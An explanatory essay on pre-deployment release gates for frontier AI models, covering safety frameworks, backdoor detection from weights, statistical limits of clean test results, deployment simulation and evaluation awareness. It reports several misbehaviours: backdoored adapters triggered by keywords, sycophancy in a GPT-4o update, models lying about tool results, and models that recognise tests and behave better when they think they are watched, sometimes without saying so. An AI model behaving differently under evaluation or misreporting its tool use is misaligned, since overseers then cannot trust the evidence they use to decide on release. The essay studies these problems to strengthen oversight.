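# Release gates and pre-deployment holds for AI models that inspection cannot clear

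## What is a release gate, and why can inspection not clear an AI model?

A release gate is a checkpoint that an AI model must pass before it is put to a given use. It may pass only after a named authority finds that it meets stated conditions. Until then, the developer withholds the model from that use, and this period is called a hold. Clearance is the finding that ends a hold, together with the evidence for it. Sign-off is the formal act by which a person or body accepts the remaining risk and permits release. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of capability of their time, because developers cannot list in advance everything a new one will be able to do.

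A developer can release a model in several ways and can place a gate before each. In internal deployment, only the developer's own staff and systems use the model. A limited release gives access to chosen outsiders. A general release gives access to any customer, but the developer still runs the model on its own machines and can alter or withdraw it. In an open-weights release, the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, run and modify, and this is hard to undo. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, points out in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that protective measures around a model work only while its developer keeps the weights secure.

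### The four parts of a gate

A full description of a gate states what triggers the hold, what standard the model must meet, who decides, and what ends the hold. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* covers all four. The trigger is a capability threshold. If a model reaches the level OpenAI calls High in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, OpenAI does not deploy it until the standard is met. In biology and chemistry, High means that the model can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. The standard is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's leadership decides, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how a hold can end. The group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends for or against deployment.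 At a higher level, Critical, the safeguards requirement also applies during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The framework's wording may change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising it.

Gates of this type depend on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do (its capabilities) or tends to do (its behaviour). Red-teaming is a less structured test in which people or other models try to provoke bad behaviour, for example with a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round the model's refusals). Safeguards are measures that limit harm, such as trained refusals, filters, access limits and monitoring. Developers often publish test results in a system card, a safety report that accompanies a model. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model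 of September 2026, OpenAI describes new rounds of automated red-teaming and repeat tests against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption of such documents as uneven, and adds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways in which people could misuse their systems.

A hold can apply at many points besides the launch. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, includes lighter evaluations each time effective compute (roughly, training computation adjusted for efficiency) doubles, after each later phase of training, before new teams get access, and before the model gets new tools. A full assessment comes before the model goes on the market. METR offers the draft as an illustration and does not recommend it as sufficient.

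Some release standards are easier for an outsider to check than others. Under the framework that METR surveyed, xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries on an internal test and had a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, an honesty benchmark. Numerical thresholds like these make it fairly clear whether a model passed, but they cover only what the test measures, and the MASK limit is lenient. A phrase like "sufficiently minimize" covers the harm that people care about but leaves almost everything to the judgement of whoever applies it.

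METR's survey covers the twelve developers that had published frameworks by December 2025. All twelve frameworks include deployment safeguards and some form of accountability. Capability thresholds, evaluation timetables, and conditions for halting deployment each appear in nine, and conditions for halting development appear in eight. Only seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, which is worrying because a threshold is of little use if testing underestimates what the model can do.

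Merely including a part in a document is a low requirement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. The scores apply to the documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document. Anthropic has since replaced the version covered in both surveys, and in May 2026 OpenAI added a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit Californian and European law. Still, the pattern for the four parts is fairly clear: developers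 usually specify the trigger and the types of safeguard, but are much vaguer about the standard, who decides, and the evidence that would end a hold.

### What happens when the evidence settles nothing

Every gate also needs a default for unclear cases, either "held until shown safe" or "released unless shown unsafe". The default determines whether someone has to make a case for releasing the model or for holding it back.

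Suppose a developer tests a model that writes software, and in 6 of 400 tasks the model leaves a security hole in the code. Three reviewers think these are ordinary mistakes of the sort that human programmers make. Two think the holes are too convenient to be accidents. Nobody can get the model to repeat them, and nobody has established whether they were accidental. With the same evidence and the same reviewers, the developer would hold the model under the rule "held until shown safe" and release it under the rule "released unless shown unsafe".

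Holding by default leads to fewer missed defects (defective models released) but more false alarms (sound models held), and releasing by default does the opposite. Which error is worse depends on what the model could do and on what would be lost by delaying it, and testing the model cannot determine this.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI follows the stricter rule. Its signatories agree to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. OpenAI extends the idea to training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. OpenAI's aspiration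 is for the documentation to amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Threshold frameworks mix the two rules. Amazon's, for example, calls for extra safeguards when evaluations demonstrate that a model has crossed a critical threshold, and the model is then held until its safeguards prove adequate. If a test misses a dangerous capability, the question of this special hold never comes up. OpenAI acknowledges the difficulty in its framework, which treats any one-time attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Anthropic's earlier policy, version 2.2, instead required its researchers to show that a model was below a threshold. They had to demonstrate that they could not get sufficiently useful results from the model, even from a version without the safety training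 that might hide them.

### Why nobody can review weights like code

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. An automatic procedure starts with random values and repeatedly adjusts them to get better results on the training material. Nobody chooses an individual weight or writes down what it is for. In program code, by contrast, a programmer wrote each line for a purpose, so a reviewer can follow the instructions, work out what happens under a given condition and find the line responsible for a fault. A trained model has no line that tells it to refuse requests for poisons, because its behaviour comes from a great many weights acting together, and the same weights also contribute to many other behaviours.

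On 2 November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could read and write the raw weights of small neural networks. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) then examined a network that Astra had written to play the video game Breakout. Astra had set only about 4% of the weights and left the rest at zero. From the weights and a description of the game, two AI models each translated the network into an ordinary Python program, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The translation worked because Astra had written the network as a program. A network trained in the usual way uses nearly all of its weights and has no such plan to recover.

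Researchers therefore often study a trained model while it runs. They record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output, and look for patterns that correspond to recognisable ideas. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, reviews the main methods. Some split activations into simpler "features", some trace how features feed into one another, and some train a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. These tools have become useful enough for developers to bring in specialists. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that in November 2026 OpenAI signed up the interpretability company Goodfire, among others, to analyse its models' internals.

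Goworek and colleagues note that one common method finds millions of features in a model, far more than people can check. A more basic limit is that activations exist only for inputs that somebody ran. *Weight Oracles* (2026) makes this point and proposes training language models to read weights instead. A record of a model's activity on ten thousand harmless questions may contain no trace of what it would do on a question nobody asked.

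Reading the weights directly would avoid that limit, so auditors took an interest in the November results. Goworek and colleagues tested the idea on deliberately corrupted language models. They gave Astra the weights as plain text, with no means of running code, and asked which of two candidates was corrupted, so guessing would be right half the time. Some candidates were whole models with 190 million weights, poisoned so that a keyword made them produce gibberish. Others were adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how an existing model behaves.

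| What Astra had to pick out | Correct answers | Did it identify the trigger or the bad behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 | No |
| Model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 | No |
| Adapter that made a model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 | No |
| Adapter with a backdoor that a keyword activates | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two reasoning settings | No |

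Even the perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. Astra correctly identified the poisoned model but mistook some rare tokens (the units of text a model works with) for the trigger, because the poisoned model had learned values for them and the clean model had hardly touched them. Those values were probably a by-product of the gibberish. Astra was also told that one model in each pair was bad, and it had the other for comparison. Someone at a release gate has neither advantage and must inspect a vastly larger model. Goworek and colleagues did the work in three days, with code that nobody had independently reviewed, so the exact rates may well change.

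Other results are also mixed. Takehi and colleagues found that Astra failed in all four attempts to tell from weights alone which of two small models was sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree with its user). It succeeded on all three pairs once it could see which words the models attended to. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on his own pairs of models, and it answered correctly six times out of six from weights alone. But Claude also tended to fill gaps with the most familiar answer, which makes an auditor a poor judge of unfamiliar defects. When Kundu asked it what language three small text models had learned from, it answered "English" in all 15 runs, although only one of the models had learned from English. In Ahmed's work on image classifiers, Claude concluded that a network that sorted satellite photographs with 99.57% accuracy had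 been trained on pictures of animals, apparently because the format resembled that of a famous dataset.

As of late 2026, inspection can sometimes show that something is wrong with a small model. To clear a large model, someone would have to establish that nothing is seriously wrong with it, and no published method comes close to doing that.

### Three kinds of defect

Some defects can be found by examining a model before anyone runs it. Kundu included ten untrained networks, and Claude identified all ten from their weights. A gate handles these defects well because checking for them takes little effort and gives a clear answer.

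Other defects show up only in testing. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weights model, tends to get stuck in loops when it reasons, and before Takehi and colleagues edited its weights, it hit its output limit 93% of the time. Anyone who gives the model a page of mathematics problems will notice this within minutes, but few people would guess it from the model's 800 million weights. Testing can also reveal refusals that give way to a reworded request, if the red team happens to try the right wording.

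Neither inspecting the weights nor testing the model reveals the hardest defects before the model is in use. For example, one of the backdoored adapters inserted malicious links and another refused all help, but only after a particular keyword. Astra did no better than chance at picking out the backdoored adapters from their weights, and a tester who never types the keyword sees a normal model. Such defects can also arise without anyone planting them. A capability may appear only when users connect the model to tools that did not exist at the time of the tests, or a fault may need a combination of circumstances too rare for any test set. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

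As tools improve, inspection can begin to detect defects it used to miss, and the results on sycophancy suggest that this has already happened with some. But the people deciding whether to release a model have only the tools available at the time. If those tools cannot detect a defect, the inspection report on a defective model will read the same as the report on a sound one.

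## How much does a clean test result prove?

When a model passes every test, its developer learns that failures are uncommon under the test conditions. A simple statistical rule gives the lowest failure rate anyone can claim from a given number of trials.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on any given trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the others. The model passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper limit on p, ask how high the failure rate would have to be for a completely clean run to happen only 5% of the time:

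(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than 1 in 20 runs of n tests would have no failures. Statisticians therefore call 3/n a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but a clean run cannot establish that.

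If a model gets through 10,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. If people use the model 100 million times a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures a day. To support a bound of 1 in 10 million, the developer would need about 30 million clean trials, and even that rate allows 10 failures a day. Ten failures a day might be acceptable if they are rude replies, but not if they are usable instructions for a weapon.

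Measuring a rare failure rate takes even more samples than showing that it is below a given limit. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million samples.

The rule also assumes that the grader, a person or another model that judges each output, catches every failure. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, a trial produces a recorded failure with probability 0.8p. A clean run then shows that 0.8p is at most about 3/n, so the bound on p rises to about 3.75/n. For 10,000 trials that is 3.75 in 10,000, or 37,500 failures a day in the example above. This correction works only if the grader misses failures at random. If it always overlooks one kind, such as a subtle security hole, no number of clean trials limits how often that kind occurs.

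### How the assumptions fail

According to Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, test results can support a failure rate only if the tester draws cases independently from the mix of inputs the system will receive in use, keeps the system unchanged, resets it between trials and judges the outcomes accurately. Engineers can come close to this with a safety device that has one narrow job, but each condition is hard to meet for language models.

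Test results are not independent when a test set contains many versions of the same thing. Kim and colleagues generated large numbers of school mathematics problems from templates, changing the names and numbers, and found that failures clustered heavily. In one template about juggling balls, around 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weights model, came from problems containing the fraction 2/7. Testing only the other fractions would have made the model look much more reliable than it was. Repeating the same prompts does not solve this. If a tester runs 100 prompts 100 times each and failure depends mostly on the prompt, the 10,000 results provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials, so the upper bound on the share of prompts that cause failures is about 3 in 100.

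Running each prompt only once can also miss harmful answers, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most probable next word. When they drew 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Some of this increase may come from grading errors. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one answer to about 63% of requests, even if every answer were harmless. Still, a single refusal is weak evidence that a request is safe, especially when a user can ask again.

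Test cases also differ from real use, sometimes on purpose. Zhao distinguishes between testing to find faults and testing to estimate how often they will cause trouble. Red-teaming is a way of finding faults. Zhao cites an old study of IBM software in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred of those would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. Red-teaming can therefore find many faults whose removal makes little difference to users. A clean red-team result is good evidence about the attacks the team tried, but it does not give a failure rate.

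Even small differences in wording can matter. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 of their requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target. For Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, the estimated chance of a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about 1 in a million. For one rewording of that question, it was 19%. A test set with only the original question would have been badly misleading.

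The rule of three applies only to the version of the system that the developer tested. Developers update a model's standing instructions, connect new tools and adjust safeguards after release, and each change weakens the earlier evidence. Test results can also be a poor guide to a model's ordinary behaviour if the model recognises that it is being tested.

### The elicitation gap

Capability tests may also miss some of what a model can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers get a model to do and what it could do with better prompts, better tools or more attempts. Ziosi and colleagues note that a frontier model's capabilities depend on its context and prompting, the tools connected to it and the systems around it. Users can combine these in ways the tester did not try.

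Suppose a model succeeds at a certain cyberattack in 1 attempt out of 100. A tester who makes ten attempts has a 90% chance of seeing only failures. A criminal who makes 500 attempts has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The tester could fix this problem by making more attempts, but if the prompt is poor or a necessary tool is missing, more attempts only give a more precise estimate of how the model performs under those conditions.

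The gap can also widen after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements in capability come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as letting the model use more computing power while it works out an answer. A model that fails a task with the computing power allowed in a release test may therefore manage it later with more.

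Some developers have treated an inconclusive result as a reason for caution. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### Replaying real conversations

Bengio and colleagues also conclude that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more often tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by OpenAI researchers to address this by building tests from real use.

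The researchers start with conversations between users and an earlier model, automatically stripped of identifying information. They choose user messages at random and delete everything after each one. The candidate model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grader (GPT-5 Thinking, with fixed instructions) labels examples of known kinds. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast rate for that kind of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers apply the same grader to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

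The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It included only users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. It excluded corporate accounts, use through OpenAI's API, the coding product Codex and any conversation with an attached file. The results may not apply to those uses, some of which carry larger risks.

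The main test was to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 categories, using users' conversations with GPT-5.2. The table lists nine of the categories, from the most accurate forecast to the least, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
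| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 22.6 | 17.6 | 45.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | 244.0 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 12.6 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

Some of these forecasts are impressive. Lying about tools (misreporting or inventing their results) more than tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. Across three releases, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Among categories whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, covers fewer categories. In the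 13 cases where the two could be compared, the simulation was right in 12 and the usual test in 7.

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as forecast. The forecasts were too low in 12 of the 20 categories. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates for a release gate because they make a model look safer than it is.

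A harder test for simulation is whether it beats the simplest forecast, that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. Williams and colleagues predicted in a preregistration that simulation would do better, but their final analysis does not support that hypothesis. Simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, but nobody knows before release which categories those will be. Simulation also beat the estimates from difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories, though the researchers do not treat that result as confirmatory because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

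The researchers filed a forecast before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the simulation after release and filed a second one. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the second forecast was fixed, so they could not have adjusted it to fit them. But the second forecast came too late to help anyone decide whether to release the model.

Most of the large errors seem to have come from differences between the simulated and real environments. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, the rates still differed from those in real use. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without this mismatch. They have since fixed one likely cause, a difference in the software that generated the replies.

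Tools are a harder problem, because a model that can edit files or send messages might do real damage during a test. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, the researchers used a language model to simulate the tools. Another model compared real and simulated sessions, and at first it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from random guessing, after the researchers gave the simulator aids including the original session, the matching code and records of past tool responses.

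Replayed conversations also look much less like tests than conventional evaluations do. A GPT-5.2 detector labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of conventional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. On this measure and two others, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real ones.

Independent evaluators can use a less accurate version of the method without OpenAI's records. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were still accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones.

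The method remains weakest on rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of a million. Their audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, but they calculate that this rules out only kinds that occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. At 100 million uses a day, an unidentified kind could still occur roughly 3,000 times a day. The calculation also holds only if the audit detects every new kind that appears at least ten times. Old conversations also contain few of the requests that people will make only after a model gains new abilities.

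### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use near misses to try to make up for the shortage of trials. A prompt that gets a refusal may still have, say, a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a harmful answer on another attempt. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. Even if a test set produces no harmful answers, some of its prompts may have much higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the pattern among the highest can suggest what a larger set would contain.

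To make a forecast, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They take the ten highest scores in the test set and work out what fraction of prompts reaches each one. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that at the top of the range the logarithm of this fraction should fall roughly in a straight line as the score increases. They fit the line and extend it. For a deployment of n prompts, the riskiest prompt should have a score near the point where

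log(1/n) = aψ + b

with a and b taken from the fitted line. Converting that score back into a probability gives the forecast.

Jones and colleagues tested this kind of forecast mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low. For most of these tests they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same information.

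A forecast with a factor-of-ten margin is imprecise, but it is still far more informative than a clean result without one. The larger concern is extrapolating too far. The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the test sets, while going from 1,000 test prompts to 100 million daily uses requires extrapolating by a factor of 100,000. Jones and colleagues also assumed that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, an assumption that attackers who adapt to the model have every reason to violate.

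Later methods need fewer samples. Angell and colleagues estimate the chance of any harmful answer, rather than of one chosen sentence. They use importance sampling, which means they alter the model's internal activity to create a less safe version, collect harmful answers from it, and weight each one by how likely the original model would have been to produce it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly querying the original model. It requires access to the weights, so an outside evaluator could not use it on a closed model without the developer's help. Kim and colleagues apply a similar idea to the choice of test problems and need up to 156 times fewer samples. However, their method relies on failures it has already found, and they excluded combinations of model and problem type that produced too few failures.

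*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates the probability of extreme behaviour, such as endless repetition, using only a model's replies to as few as 200 queries. The method generates its own artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use. A developer can use it to compare two candidate models under the same conditions, but not to predict how many failures will occur after release.

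Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) present the most serious challenge to these forecasts in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They used Jones and colleagues' method on real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. They explain that if real use includes a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test set, the fitted line describes only the other prompts. And if a model's behaviour on common prompts reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only the common ones can succeed.

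Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test group and a large "deployment" group, and adjust the model so that results on the small group better predict the worst results in the large one. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold. The approach is promising, but they have tried it only on language models of up to 8 billion parameters and on simple simulated agents.

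## Can a model pass its tests and still be defective?

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were using. The update did well in its pre-launch checks but was markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

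### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks. The company ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. It also ran safety evaluations, mostly for harm a malicious user could do. Experienced staff talked to the model in sessions the company calls "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares how people rate and use two versions of a product.

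The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the good results and released the update because the trial users had responded well.

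The A/B test was badly suited to detecting sycophancy because it measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like agreement. The same preference had probably helped to cause the problem. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it on its own.

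The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems, such as problems with deception, hallucination or personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers could try some models early and comment.

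The programmer Willison (2025) considers the biggest mistake to be trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. That seems right about this launch, but it is hard to turn into a general rule. If testers often feel uneasy about sound models, a gate that holds every model that makes some tester uneasy will produce many false alarms. OpenAI's new commitment allows it to block a launch on such evidence but doesn't specify how much is enough.

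### Models that recognise tests

A sycophancy test can fill the gap that the GPT-4o update exposed. Extra tests help less against evaluation awareness, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the clues include inconsistent replies from simulated tools, artificial data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular reaction. More capable models notice these clues more easily, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. Even a replay of a real conversation can be recognisable as a test if the simulated tools make mistakes.

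Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell evaluation transcripts from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. They tried several wordings of the question and chose up to five that worked best for each model. Their measure, AUROC, is roughly the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

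The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family scored highest. These figures are somewhat sensitive to the choice of transcripts. Every judge rated text written by Claude models as more like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in ratings. Li and colleagues only partly corrected for this because some of their groups of transcripts were small.

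The experiment measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked. To study whether a model thinks about being tested unprompted, researchers often read its written reasoning. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which mentioned being tested in about 20% of cases early in training and 80% late in training. Such counts give only a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test, because it can recognise one without mentioning it.

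Counting how often a model says it suspects a test can be misleading. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* gives results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned its suspicion in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Someone who looked only at the second pair of numbers would conclude that the problem was shrinking. Anthropic noticed the discrepancy, and according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model can often distinguish tests from real use without saying so.

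For the newest Anthropic figures, an investigator used interpretability tools to review each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) lists the share of transcripts scoring 6 or more: 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

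*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between test prompts and real ones in all six models it examined. It also points out that developers' reports use different metrics, some for what a model represents internally and others for what it writes or does. These percentages therefore can't be compared with one another, and the trend within each measure is more informative than the level. Most measures are trending upwards. The main exception is how often models mention the test, though that rate rose sharply again with Claude Sonnet 5, and in June 2026 Anthropic described it as "significantly higher than in prior models".

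### What recognition does to a clean result

Passing a set of tests is evidence that a model is sound only if a defective model would have been less likely to pass. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a serious defect, and the tests expose it nine times out of ten. All 900 sound models pass, along with 10 defective ones, so passing lowers the chance that a model is defective from 10% to about 1%.

Now suppose that 80 of the 100 defective models recognise the tests and behave well throughout, and that the tests expose 18 of the other 20. Then 82 defective models pass along with the 900 sound ones, so a model that passes has about an 8% chance of being defective, only slightly lower than the 10% chance before testing.

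The sound models in this example may recognise the tests as often as the defective ones do. A capable model that reads carefully may notice an implausible email address or a suspiciously convenient password, and this is not a defect if the model would have behaved the same way anyway. Recognition alone is therefore weak evidence about whether a model is defective. It does make a clean result less reassuring, and how much less depends on whether recognising a test changes the model's behaviour.

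The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) concludes that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In experiments, some models have knowingly behaved better when they expected their developers to act on the behaviour observed. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. In May 2026 Anthropic reported "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8, with only modest effects on its behaviour.

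An informal experiment from November 2026 found a much larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task with an illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of attempts, and in 53% when the prompt also said the task was part of a behavioural benchmark. The same addition cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and tried only one change to the prompt, chosen because it seemed the most telling in an earlier experiment. Still, a drop that large would be enough to make a bad model look acceptable.

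Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Infobae describes a study published on 3 November 2026 by the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% in real use. Yet all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

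The models' success depended on what they guessed the test was for. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When it guessed that it should be resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, which would be a reason to distrust a warning, it succeeded in only 22.8%. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched tests to real cases only approximately and studied only six models. If the finding holds up, evaluators cannot correct for evaluation awareness simply by assuming that models will behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests.

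cheema makes a related complaint about Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2. It reports how often awareness shaped a choice, but gives little or no estimate of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. A person deciding on release needs that estimate more than the 43%.

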